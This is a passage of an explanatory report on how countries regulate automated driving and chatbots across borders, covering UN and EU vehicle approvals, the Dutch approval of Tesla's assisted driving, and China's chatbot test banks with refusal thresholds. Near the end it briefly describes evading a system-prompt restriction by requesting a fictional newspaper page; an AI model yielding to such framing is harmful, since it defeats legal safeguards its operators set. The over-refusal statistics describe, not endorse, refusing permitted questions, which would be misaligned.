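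The maker submits its details, and the German authority informs the French one on 1 March. The German authority may grant the approval on 31 March at the earliest. During those 30 days, the French authority comments that the maker's tests include very few motorcycles between lanes. The comment concerns a general driving skill as well as French law, because the law changes what traffic looks like. A system that has encountered little but German traffic may be worse at noticing motorcycles in France, where that skill matters most.

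The German authority could ask the maker for tests on French motorways, approve the system for Germany alone until the maker has done those tests, or decide that the existing evidence is enough. The proposal lets France comment on the approval but not veto it. If Germany grants the approval over France's objection and France applies Regulation 157, France must accept the car.

France would still have two ways to protect its roads. First, the UN regulation requires systems to comply with local traffic rules, so a system that breaks French rules also breaks the regulation. France could ban the car under the 1958 Agreement's safeguard for products that do not comply, but only after it has found a violation. Second, French traffic law determines whether a driver in France may use the system at all.

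### The power each country keeps

The EU wrote this second power into its own law before the UN texts existed. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, from August 2022, sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Its preamble preserves the right of member states "to regulate the circulation and the safety of operation" of these vehicles in traffic. A member state can therefore accept that a shuttle is properly built and still keep it off a particular road.

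Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention similarly separates a technical condition from a condition on how the system may operate. Regulation 185 will give countries that apply it an international text for the technical condition, but each country will still set its own rules on operation. So Regulation 185 gives makers a way to sell a system in many countries at once, but does not guarantee that anyone there will be allowed to use it.

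The EU also limited registrations of fully automated vehicles, admitting them under a small-series scheme that allowed at most 1,500 of each type per year across the Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible in March 2026, starting with automated valet parking, where a car parks itself and returns when its user calls it.

The valet-parking rules are far more specific than GTR 26. They limit the car to 30 km/h and require it to avoid every collision with people or obstacles that cross its path. The car must also stop for the smallest road user it can detect, even behind a curve on a ramp. Two tests concern traffic rules. In one, the car must give way as it leaves a parking space, and in the other it must yield properly when another vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time.

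Even here, each approval authority sets the exact pass and fail criteria, based on the regulation's requirements. Two authorities could therefore apply different criteria to the same test, which leaves some room for approval shopping. Still, the rules show that concrete limits are possible when the car moves slowly in a confined space and has few situations to handle, though a city street presents too many situations for a list of this kind.

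### China and the United States

The two countries with the largest driverless fleets are likely to use GTR 26 in very different ways. China told GRVA in January 2026 that it was preparing a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions to suit its legal system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The 1998 Agreement allows this. A foreign maker could probably reuse much of a safety case prepared for Europe, but it would also have to meet China's extra provisions and undergo a Chinese check even if it had European approval.

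In the United States, NHTSA published the draft for public comment the same month, before the vote in Geneva. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the requirements were feasible and beneficial, whether they conflicted with American safety standards, and how they might affect innovation. It also invited supporting data. The agency later extended the 30-day comment period. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the state and provincial officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supported the draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

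The United States would have difficulty adopting the text as written, because American law requires federal safety standards to be objective, and "free from unreasonable risk" is not objective enough. Sidley concluded that the United States would almost certainly not make the GTR binding, though the GTR might influence what American regulators regard as good evidence.

NHTSA has since turned to voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket on possible chapters for the guidance, including safety management, the safety case and work zones. Another proposed chapter, "Adherence to Multi-Jurisdictional Laws", concerns the American version of the problem that GRVA discussed in 2021. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, so the guidance will not be final soon.

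### The guidance document

Authorities that must judge a safety case need a shared idea of what a good one contains. The drafters have been writing a guidance and interpretation document to accompany both texts. It explains terms, describes the kind of evidence a maker might offer, and provides reporting templates with thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the document as supporting the requirements without adding obligations, so an authority does not break the regulation merely by departing from it.

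Countries disagreed about how quickly to finish the guidance. Some wanted it early, while others feared that changing the agreed timetable would disrupt their national consultations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GRVA sent a version to WP.29 for its November 2026 session, with possible adoption in March 2027. If Regulation 185 takes effect at the end of January, authorities could receive the first applications before the guidance is official. The gap would be short, and authorities can consult the draft, but early approvals may set precedents.

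GRVA has also set up implementation workshops, which first met on 15 October 2026. Canada, France and Japan chair the workshops, which cover both treaties and let authorities compare how they interpret the same clause.

### Does a process standard hide disagreement?

One could argue that governments agreed on these texts so widely because the texts leave the difficult question unanswered. Governments can all support a safety case, an audit and a ban on unreasonable risk while meaning quite different things by them. Drafters working under the 1998 Agreement have a particular reason to prefer such language, because a single objection can block a GTR.

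In September 2026, three months after the vote, Britain submitted a paper identifying requirements in Regulation 185 that had no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that had no matching requirement, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to clarify when a user is "suitably engaged" to take back control. Their proposal would require the user to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded properly to the handover. They also warned that a reader could take the existing text to mean that the car must start handing over whenever the user asks, even if the user isn't ready.

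Several of these look like ordinary drafting faults in a long text, and the drafters are already working on them. What "suitably engaged" means is a more serious question, because a car that hands control to someone in the wrong seat could kill people.

The drafters have good reasons for avoiding a list of tests. The preamble to the EU's 2022 regulation, on EUR-Lex, explains that automated driving is so complex that performance tests need support from the maker's own documentation and safety management. The diesel scandal is another reason, because a fixed test is easier to cheat than an authority that can question any claim in a safety case and demand a new test. Numerical limits set in 2026 might also have favored one type of sensor or software and excluded a better one.

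The objection is weak for traffic law. The texts leave each country's rules alone and require makers to follow them, so the disagreement between England and France about which side of the road to drive on remains visible. The objection is much stronger on how safe a car must be. Suppose a maker's evidence points to 0.8 injury crashes per million kilometers. If one authority believes that a competent and careful driver would have 1.0 and another believes 0.5, the first would approve the car and the second would refuse it, even though both are applying the same sentence.

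Under GTR 26 the second country can make its own judgment, but if it applies Regulation 185 it must accept the first country's approval. Vague wording therefore does more damage under the treaty with the stronger recognition requirement. A manufacturer that knew how the two authorities read the standard would apply to the first. The audits, comment periods and workshops may bring such readings closer together, but none requires an authority to adopt another authority's benchmark.

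*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international federation of motoring organizations (FIA), calls the texts the beginning of an evolving framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". Data from cars in service could eventually let regulators replace some of the judgment with limits, and the drafting group has planned its next phase of work through 2028. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a move in the opposite direction, a management system for AI in vehicles that would regulate the technology through company processes, without a new approval for each model update. That would suit software that changes every few weeks, but a receiving authority would be accepting cars whose behavior had changed since anyone examined them.

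## Tesla's driver assistance in Europe: recognition put to a vote

No authority has yet approved a car under Regulation 185. Instead, a driver assistance system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has forced EU countries to decide whether to accept another country's judgment of how a machine drives. The system steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, in cities and on motorways, while the driver watches the road and may keep both hands off the wheel. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026. The EU's member states are due to vote on it on 15 December.

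### Rules for a system that only assists

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect in September 2024 and covers systems that help with steering and speed over a sustained period while the driver stays responsible. Because such systems do not always perform perfectly, its requirements are worded in three ways. "The system shall" means that the system must always comply, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" means that it should generally comply, though circumstances may prevent it. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that are hard to test on the road, so the authority examines the design instead.

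How strictly a system must follow local law depends largely on the wording of each requirement. The system shall display the speed limit it has detected but shall only aim to detect the right one. When it starts a maneuver itself, it shall be designed to follow national traffic rules. When the driver orders the maneuver, the system assists but does not ensure that the maneuver is legal. The introduction acknowledges that compliance "might not be fully achievable due to the complexity and variety of rules" across countries, and treats the driver's continued involvement as making up for this.

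Regulation 171 therefore relies on a human for local knowledge, much as the road traffic conventions rely on a Dutch visitor driving in England. That is reasonable as long as the human pays attention, but according to the introduction, drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better.

The rules on speed are more exact. The driver may set a maximum speed, and the system must give a visual signal when the car exceeds the speed limit it has detected. If the car enters a zone with a limit below the current maximum, the system must automatically lower the maximum to that limit. Paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 forbids the system to let the driver set "a default offset" above the limit, so a driver can choose to go faster on one stretch of road but cannot set the car to exceed every limit.

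### Article 39

Tesla's system does not fit these rules. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which sets out the company's evidence for regulators, lists five exemptions that it wants from an amended version of Regulation 171:

- On highways, the system may start maneuvers itself and need not ask for hands on the wheel, as long as a camera can watch the driver.
- The same applies on all other roads.
- It may start a maneuver even if it has detected that the driver is distracted or is warning the driver about it.
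- It may corner harder than the regulation allows.
- In certain cases it may exceed the detected speed limit to match the traffic around it.

Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 works much like the 1958 Agreement's exemption for new technology. A national authority that finds a product at least as safe and clean as the current rules require can approve it provisionally for its own country and ask the European Commission to authorize it for the whole Union. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that other member states may choose whether to recognize the provisional approval in the meantime.

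The Commission's decision depends on a vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where every member state has a seat. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the vote succeeds, the approval becomes valid in all 27 states, including those that voted against it. If the members reject it, the Dutch approval lapses after six months and so do the national approvals based on it, according to the Danish road authority, as cited by Claims Journal.

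Under Article 39, each state first decides whether to recognize the approval on its own territory, then votes on whether every state must recognize it. This gives the receiving authorities far more power than they have over the approval of a headlamp.

If the vote succeeds, the Commission must also take steps to adapt the general rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171, according to *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every maker could use the technology. ETSC objects that a committee meeting behind closed doors would in effect decide the future of assisted driving in Europe, with no formal way for outsiders to comment. The complaint is fair, because the procedure looks like an exemption for one company but can lead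 to new rules for every maker. Ford earlier used Article 39 for hands-free driving on motorways, and makers can now get ordinary approval for such systems.

### The Dutch review

Tesla had strong commercial reasons to hurry. Its sales in Europe fell 27% in 2025, and it has called approval crucial to raising them, according to Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*.

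Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of correspondence between Tesla and regulators in seven European countries. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes Tesla's exchanges with RDW, the Dutch regulator. In November 2024 a Tesla employee told RDW that starting vehicle tests by the end of the month was "mission critical for our leadership", and that the leadership would judge RDW's goodwill by whether it met that date. In April 2025 Tesla called RDW's €365,000 invoice for five months of work extremely high and said it would not pay until it received an hour-by-hour account for every employee on the project. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW might reduce its effort.

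Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector traveling to watch the tests. RDW offered to monitor part of the testing remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to go too deep into technical details.

Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and were concerned about RDW's impartiality, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). RDW did not comment on the emails themselves, but said that it assesses all makers' systems objectively and independently, and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of the work.

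The emails show that Tesla tried to shrink the review and that RDW gave way on some points. They do not show that RDW missed a fault as a result. They also do not explain why Tesla chose the Netherlands, so they do not establish approval shopping. But an authority that bills a company for its review is in a poor position to argue with it about how thorough the review should be. This problem matters more under Article 39 than it would for a purely national approval, because other countries' regulators have relied heavily on the Dutch research.

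### RDW's evidence

RDW granted the provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than eighteen months of examination. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW relied on more than 1,000 test runs by its own staff, totaling more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometers that test vehicles had driven in Europe with the system. RDW compared data from these vehicles with data from the newest Tesla models without the system, checked how Tesla had collected the figures, and had its own data experts review the statistics.

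A recent Tesla is a demanding baseline, because it already has automatic emergency braking and the other safety equipment that EU law requires. A comparison with the average car on the road, which is about twelve years old, would have made the system look better.

RDW's conclusion has become more modest since the approval. In April RDW said strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In June it said the system was "at least as safe", which is all Article 39 requires.

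By then nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is good evidence against a common and serious fault, but almost no evidence about the rate of deaths. At one death per 100 million miles, the rate used earlier for human drivers, there would be 0.15 deaths on average in 24 million kilometers (15 million miles), so the chance of seeing none would be 86% even if the system were no safer than people. RDW now at least requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, so a pattern should show up sooner.

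### What the critics dispute

RDW has not published the data, because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information during the approval process. Most of the public argument has therefore been about Tesla's dashboard.

According to the dashboard, Teslas in North America had 40 to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with the system on than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic density, lighting or the difficulty of the situation. This could skew the comparison, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. If they turn it off in heavy snow, for example, those harder miles are counted as human driving.

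The system had driven far less in Europe, where the dashboard's figures for 2025 add up to about 756,000 miles with the system and 8.9 billion in comparable Teslas without it. The seven traffic-safety researchers whom Reuters consulted considered the European sample too small to compare crash rates. Tesla had instead used measures such as hard braking, sharp cornering, honking and turn-signal use. The researchers said that honking and signaling are poor indicators of danger, and that hard braking is better but has no well-established relation to crash rates. They also objected that Tesla's engineering drivers had driven the European test cars, while ordinary owners drove the others. None of them found evidence in the study that the system prevents fatal crashes.

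Tesla also tested the system on fixed routes in six European cities. It reports more than 230,000 individual tests, a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical event. These results are more relevant to European traffic, but a high pass rate can still leave many failures. At roundabouts, the system passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests, so it failed about 77. For the third exemption, Tesla cites North American data in which 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after a warning to the driver. Tesla offers this low rate as a sign that drivers pay attention, but it still amounts to about 13 million lane changes.

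Six days after the approval, ETSC published *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked for proof of safety benefits beyond those of the crash-avoidance equipment that every new car must have, and cited American insurance research that had found little evidence of any. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system in other member states, and pointed to two US federal investigations, one into running red lights and other traffic violations and the other into whether the system detects when glare or dirt impairs its cameras.

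RDW had said that the American and European versions are not comparable. If so, the American investigations are weaker evidence about the system's safety in Europe, and so are the nearly two billion miles that Tesla's drivers covered with it in 2025, almost all of them in North America. The strongest evidence for the Dutch decision is therefore RDW's own testing, which outsiders cannot check.

In June the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval despite the criticism, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). RDW denied that Tesla had given it misleading data.

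### Who accepted the approval and who waited

Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium and Denmark had all recognized the Dutch approval by 12 June. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern, but that the country had accepted the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority also stressed that drivers are responsible for keeping to the limit. Both countries could make this argument without a new safety assessment.

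Finland was not ready to decide. Traficom viewed the system positively overall and noted that it often made safer decisions than a human, but worried about the system making a mistake on an icy road. A driver whose hands are off the wheel must reach for it, possibly while the system is turning it, and keep watching the traffic throughout. Traficom was also examining how the system overtakes on two-way roads with bends and hills. The agency saw little urgency, because only about 6,500 cars in Finland could use the system.

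Sweden's objection was narrower. Five days after the Dutch approval, Hans Nordin, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, wrote that he was "quite surprised" that Tesla let the system speed. The issue might have come up sooner if receiving authorities had been given advance notice, as regulators proposed for Regulation 157 that same month. On 30 April a separate body, the Swedish Transport Administration, wrote to the EU committee recommending a vote against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed the speed limit. The Transport Agency, which holds Sweden's seat, raised its own concerns with Tesla and RDW but had not settled on a position by June.

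The European version could exceed the speed limit in two ways. "Contextual Max Speed" adapts the car's speed to the surrounding traffic, and "Speed Offset" lets the driver choose a margin above the detected limit, at first up to 50%. Tesla had left some of the American driving modes, including one called Mad Max, out of the European version from the start.

### The margin on a 50 km/h street

Where the limit is 50 km/h, a 50% margin allows 75 km/h and a 10% margin allows 55 km/h. Suppose a child steps into the road just far enough ahead for a car at 50 km/h to stop in time. Assume one second to react and firm braking on a dry road, at 7 meters per second squared.

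| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 0 |
| 55 km/h | 32 m | 28 km/h |
| 75 km/h | 52 m | 66 km/h |

At 75 km/h the car has barely begun to slow down when it hits the child. Even with the smaller margin, the car hits a child it would otherwise have narrowly missed, though the child is much more likely to survive.

The margin limits how far the car can exceed the speed limit, and the system does not always use all of it. Traficom reports two arguments for allowing a margin: the system sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise drive too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit may disrupt faster traffic. If the system reads a 50 km/h limit as 30 km/h, a 50% margin lets the car reach 45 km/h, while a 10% margin holds it to 33 km/h.

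But reading a limit as too high is more dangerous than reading it as too low. If the system reads a 30 km/h limit as 50 km/h, the larger margin allows 75 km/h, two and a half times the legal speed. When the system reads a limit as too low, the driver can press the accelerator, so a small margin is mostly an inconvenience. Tesla examined 708 European samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car went no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This supports letting the car adapt to traffic, but it does not justify a margin that the driver sets in advance. Tesla's summary of its exemption requests does not mention such a margin.

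### From 50% to 10%

France was among the most vocal critics, citing concerns about speed and driver monitoring. It first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then said in September that it would run its own tests. That month ETSC called on the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). In October Germany's transport minister backed fast approval across the EU, and Tesla offered to rename the product, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (2026).

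On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum speed margin in Europe from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Tesla also tightened driver monitoring and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. The old name had been a problem under Regulation 171, whose introduction discourages marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading.

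Ten percent is still an offset, and the original text of paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 does not exempt small offsets. The regulation allows reasonable technical tolerances, such as for an inaccurate speedometer, but a margin the driver selects is not a measuring error. The change also falls short of what the Swedish Transport Administration had asked for.

Italy endorsed the system in November, becoming the twelfth member state to support it (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The committee had been expected to vote in October but postponed its discussion again, to 15 December. On 4 December the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said that France would vote in favor. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) adds that France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads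 and prompt attention to feedback from drivers there.

The members had not voted as of 5 December. If all twelve vote in line with their national decisions, France would bring the total to thirteen, two short of the fifteen required. A country that recognized the approval may still vote against it, and Estonia had not decided how to vote when Reuters asked in June. France's vote matters especially because of the population threshold. The Netherlands and the first four countries to follow it have only about 9% of the EU's people, whereas Germany, France and Italy have about 47%.

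### Who set the behavior

The receiving states had the most influence over the speed margin. RDW had accepted 50%, and the Dutch approval did not require Tesla to lower it. Reuters attributes the change to pressure from France, Germany and other countries. Sweden had made the stricter demand months earlier, but it has just over 2% of the EU's population and could not have blocked the vote alone.

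Tesla still chose how to respond. Removing the offset would have satisfied every country's rule on this point, because meeting the strictest limit on speeding also meets the looser ones. The two map laws differ in this respect, since complying with one does not mean complying with the other. Tesla could also have kept the 50% offset for Dutch drivers and disabled the function in Sweden. It could have made this split at a late stage with little extra work, since the system must already know which country it is in to respect the national maximum speed. Instead, Tesla offered one margin for all of Europe, between what RDW had approved and what the Swedes wanted. That makes sense for a company that needs a majority but not unanimity. As a result, Dutch drivers lost a setting that their own authority had judged acceptable.

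Tesla has so far kept hands-free driving, although ETSC and Finland both questioned whether a driver can take back the wheel quickly enough. It responded by tightening driver monitoring. One likely reason Tesla has been able to keep the feature is that this objection is harder to check than one about speeding. Any official can compare 75 km/h with a road sign, but judging how quickly a distracted driver grabs a moving wheel takes experiments. RDW spent eighteen months on its tests, and few of the states that will vote on recognition have done anything similar.

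## Chatbots under national content rules

Tesla could have complied with every European country's speeding rules by removing its speed offset. National rules on what a chatbot may tell people often can't all be met with a single change like that, because one country forbids an answer that users elsewhere are entitled to and may also require a different answer to the same question.

Democracies have rules of this kind too. Italy bans publishing opinion polls in the fifteen days before an election, while Germans can read new polls until the day before they vote. During that period, a chatbot that tells a user in Rome which party is ahead may break Italian law, though the same answer would be lawful in Munich. As with India's map law, it is unclear whether a reply to one person counts as publication. China's rules are far broader and come with a test that has numerical pass marks.

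### The measures of 2023

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, output that incites subversion or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can ask other bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

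The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a Chinese company that offers a model only to users abroad.

China's system for approving chatbots resembles vehicle type approval more than self-certification. A provider whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, publishes a list of the services it has cleared. Any company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must be on it, according to Tolomia's *Apple Intelligence wins China approval* (2026). A company that only builds an app on a cleared model goes through a lighter registration with a provincial office.

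The measures are general. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of the security requirements as the practical detail that supports the measures. The final version is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the full text in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

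The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, points out that such a standard effectively becomes mandatory once the CAC relies on it. CSET is less sure about the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete hard and change their models quickly.

### The test banks

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of socialist values, including inciting separatism, "harming the national image" and spreading false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongdoing, infringement of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields like medicine.

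For the assessment, the standard calls for three banks of questions:

- At least 2,000 questions that test whether the model's output contains any of the 31 risks.
- At least 500 questions that the model must refuse.
- At least 500 questions that the model must not refuse.

Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the first bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the listed risks. They draw at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions from the second bank and no more than 5% of those from the third.

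Suppose a company's model gets these results:

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output free of listed risks | 1,000 | At least 900 | 938 | Pass |
| Must refuse | 300 | At least 285 refused | 288 refused | Pass |
| Must not refuse | 300 | At most 15 refused | 21 refused | Fail |

The model fails overall because the standard requires every result to be satisfactory, and the model refused 7% of the questions it should have answered. If the company made it less cautious, wrong refusals might fall from 21 to 14, but five more forbidden questions might also get through. The model would then refuse 283 questions in the second test and fail that test instead. To pass both, it has to get better at telling the two groups of questions apart, which a general change in caution won't achieve.

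Chance also affects the results with samples of 300. A model that wrongly refuses 7% of all such questions would still pass the third test about one time in ten.

A model cannot pass the third bank by refusing every question about China, although blanket refusal was enough to satisfy both map laws. It must answer questions about China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. Its answers must also avoid the 31 risks, so a reply about Chinese history that harms the national image counts against it. If another country's users expect, or its laws require, a frank answer to the same question, no uniform product can satisfy both countries.

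The standard describes the question banks but does not include the questions. Companies have to guess which questions their models should refuse and which they should answer, and this changes over time because they must update the banks at least monthly and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords at least weekly. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also ask models their own questions. Domestic companies have some advantage in guessing because Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard.

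Two further provisions make it difficult to bring in a foreign model unchanged. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model puts out directly, before other processing. Read literally, this definition means a company can't reach the 90% mark by placing a filter in front of an unaltered model. The standard also bars any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Much of the foreign press would probably exceed that limit. A company that takes the limit seriously has to split its Chinese version from the others before training begins, when splitting is most expensive.

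### Staying out

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it also began blocking developers there from using its models through their own software. A company that stays out keeps its answers the same everywhere it operates and does not have to build the restrictions. But OpenAI's absence is weak evidence about the effect of the content rules alone, because China already blocked ChatGPT and American companies have security and political reasons to keep their models away from Chinese users.

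Staying out also does nothing for those users' access to information. They turn to domestic chatbots, which have to pass the same tests.

### Apple and a local partner's model

Apple sells too many phones in China to stay out. It introduced its AI features, Apple Intelligence, in other markets in 2024, but Chinese buyers have waited more than two years for them. According to Apple World Today, Chinese regulators warned that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local ones. Apple considered models from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek before choosing Alibaba, according to TechYes.

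The CAC registered Apple's on-device service in July 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the features will use models from Alibaba and Baidu. Before launch, the industry ministry also had to issue permits for adding Alibaba's models to the phones. It had done so by mid-October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Apple announced the arrangement on 31 October and planned the public release for December.

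The Chinese version of Apple's AI uses Alibaba's Qwen where other versions use ChatGPT. Siri can pass questions to Qwen, and users can ask it to write text or identify what the camera sees. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) adds that the phone asks for permission before sending Qwen a question, document or image. The first release does not include Apple's newest version of Siri.

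Apple Intelligence and Alibaba's two models have separate registration numbers, according to *国行Apple智能来了* (2026), from the Chinese portal 凤凰网. So the CAC has cleared a foreign company's own service, at least with a local partner involved. The partner may still have a large role. *iOS 27代码确认* (2026), also from 凤凰网, describes a privacy text in a test version of Apple's software that attributes the safety mechanism to a local partner and provides for automatic updates.

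This matches the standard's section on models that run on a device, which requires a security module that checks output against keyword lists, receives regular updates and keeps safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence is one step closer to launching in China* mentions a February 2025 report that Alibaba would be able to change Apple Intelligence's output to meet censorship rules. If that is how it works, a company other than Apple decides what Apple Intelligence may show users on Apple's own phones.

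MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that phones sold in mainland China keep the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence abroad. Apple applied a similar rule in 2025, when the features were still unavailable in China. 9to5Mac found that owners of phones bought there could not turn them on in any country. A phone bought elsewhere lost them only if it was in mainland China and its owner's account was registered there.

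Apple's method depends on where a phone was sold, unlike traffic law, which depends on where the driver is. A French visitor's phone could therefore keep working normally in Shanghai, while a Chinese student who moves to Toronto will keep Beijing's filter until she buys another phone. The method is hard to evade, since no software setting changes where a phone was sold. But the 2023 measures do not seem to require it, because they concern services to the public in the mainland.

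### OpenAI and one model adapted to each country

In May 2025, OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a program to build AI infrastructure and adapted products with governments. Its goal for the first phase was ten national or regional projects (OpenAI, 2025). At the time, Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) said a big question was how much the company would be willing to customize ChatGPT.

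*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published by OpenAI on 6 February 2026, partly addresses how far a chatbot can be adapted to a country. A local version may change the language and tone and may suit the country's institutions. In Estonia, for example, OpenAI is testing a ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. The limits on these changes come from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave.

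OpenAI does not allow any use of its models to enable mass surveillance, persecution or serious violence, to manipulate people, or to erode their participation in civic life. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, it also promises that users will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and that localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI adds that it will never use system messages, its hidden instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in these products.

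ChatGPT may leave out what a country's law forbids, but it must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added. For the Italian voter, ChatGPT could describe the parties' programs and say that it left out polling figures because of the pre-election ban.

The notice serves part of the same purpose as the label on the bottle in the Cassis de Dijon case. A reader who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere, if the state lets her. But the notice doesn't fully reconcile OpenAI's promises with each other, because an account of a protest that leaves out the deaths has a different balance of facts from one that includes them, even with a notice underneath.

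This approach would probably not work in China. A notice that ChatGPT had removed information about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would reveal that such information exists. And where the Chinese standard requires an answer, leaving information out and explaining why might count as a refusal.

The United Arab Emirates, which became the program's first partner in May 2025, may provide a real test. In early 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, on a ChatGPT for the country that would use the local dialect and might restrict some content. OpenAI's February statement mentions other countries but names only Estonia. Emirati law punishes online insults to the state and its leaders, so a question about a jailed critic would show whether the chatbot answers, tells the user it is withholding information, or omits it without saying so.

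The promises about notices and the balance of facts cover only products that OpenAI offers directly. If a government or local company ran a chatbot under its own name on OpenAI's models, the general prohibitions would still apply, but those promises would not. OpenAI can also rewrite the Model Spec. Outsiders can at least test the promises about ChatGPT by asking it the same questions from two countries and comparing the answers.

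### How a company builds a local version

Suppose that a company wants its chatbot to withhold opinion polls from users in Italy during the fifteen-day ban and nowhere else.

A chatbot company applying Italian rules first needs to know which users are in Italy. It can use the internet address, the phone's GPS location, the account's country or, like Apple, the place of sale. xAI has used location to block one feature of its chatbot Grok, the editing of certain images. Location signals can conflict, and users can fake some of them. A user in Rome with a virtual private network can appear to be in Munich. Even without one, a German tourist's phone in Rome may show a German internet address, because mobile operators often route roaming traffic through the home country.

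The easiest way for the company to change the answer is to add a line to the hidden text that the model receives before each conversation, telling it not to report Italian polls until after the vote. An engineer can add the line in minutes and delete it on election night. But models follow instructions imperfectly. A user might get around this instruction by asking for a fictional newspaper's front page, and a long list of them for each country would make errors more likely.

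A filter is a separate program that checks the question or the answer, using keywords or a smaller model. It works even if the main model fails to follow its instructions, but it also blocks legal answers. Suppose users in Italy hold ten million conversations a day, of which 10,000 would reveal a forbidden poll. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 9,500 illegal answers and 99,900 legal ones, so more than nine in ten blocked answers would be legal. A narrower filter would block fewer legal answers but let more polls through.

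With retrieval, the system looks up the relevant local rule in a database and gives it to the model along with the question. This scales better than writing every country's rules into one instruction, and lawyers can update the database without changing the model. The answer depends on whether the database is current and whether the system finds the right entry. The model also has to interpret the law, for example by deciding whether a betting market's odds count as an opinion poll.

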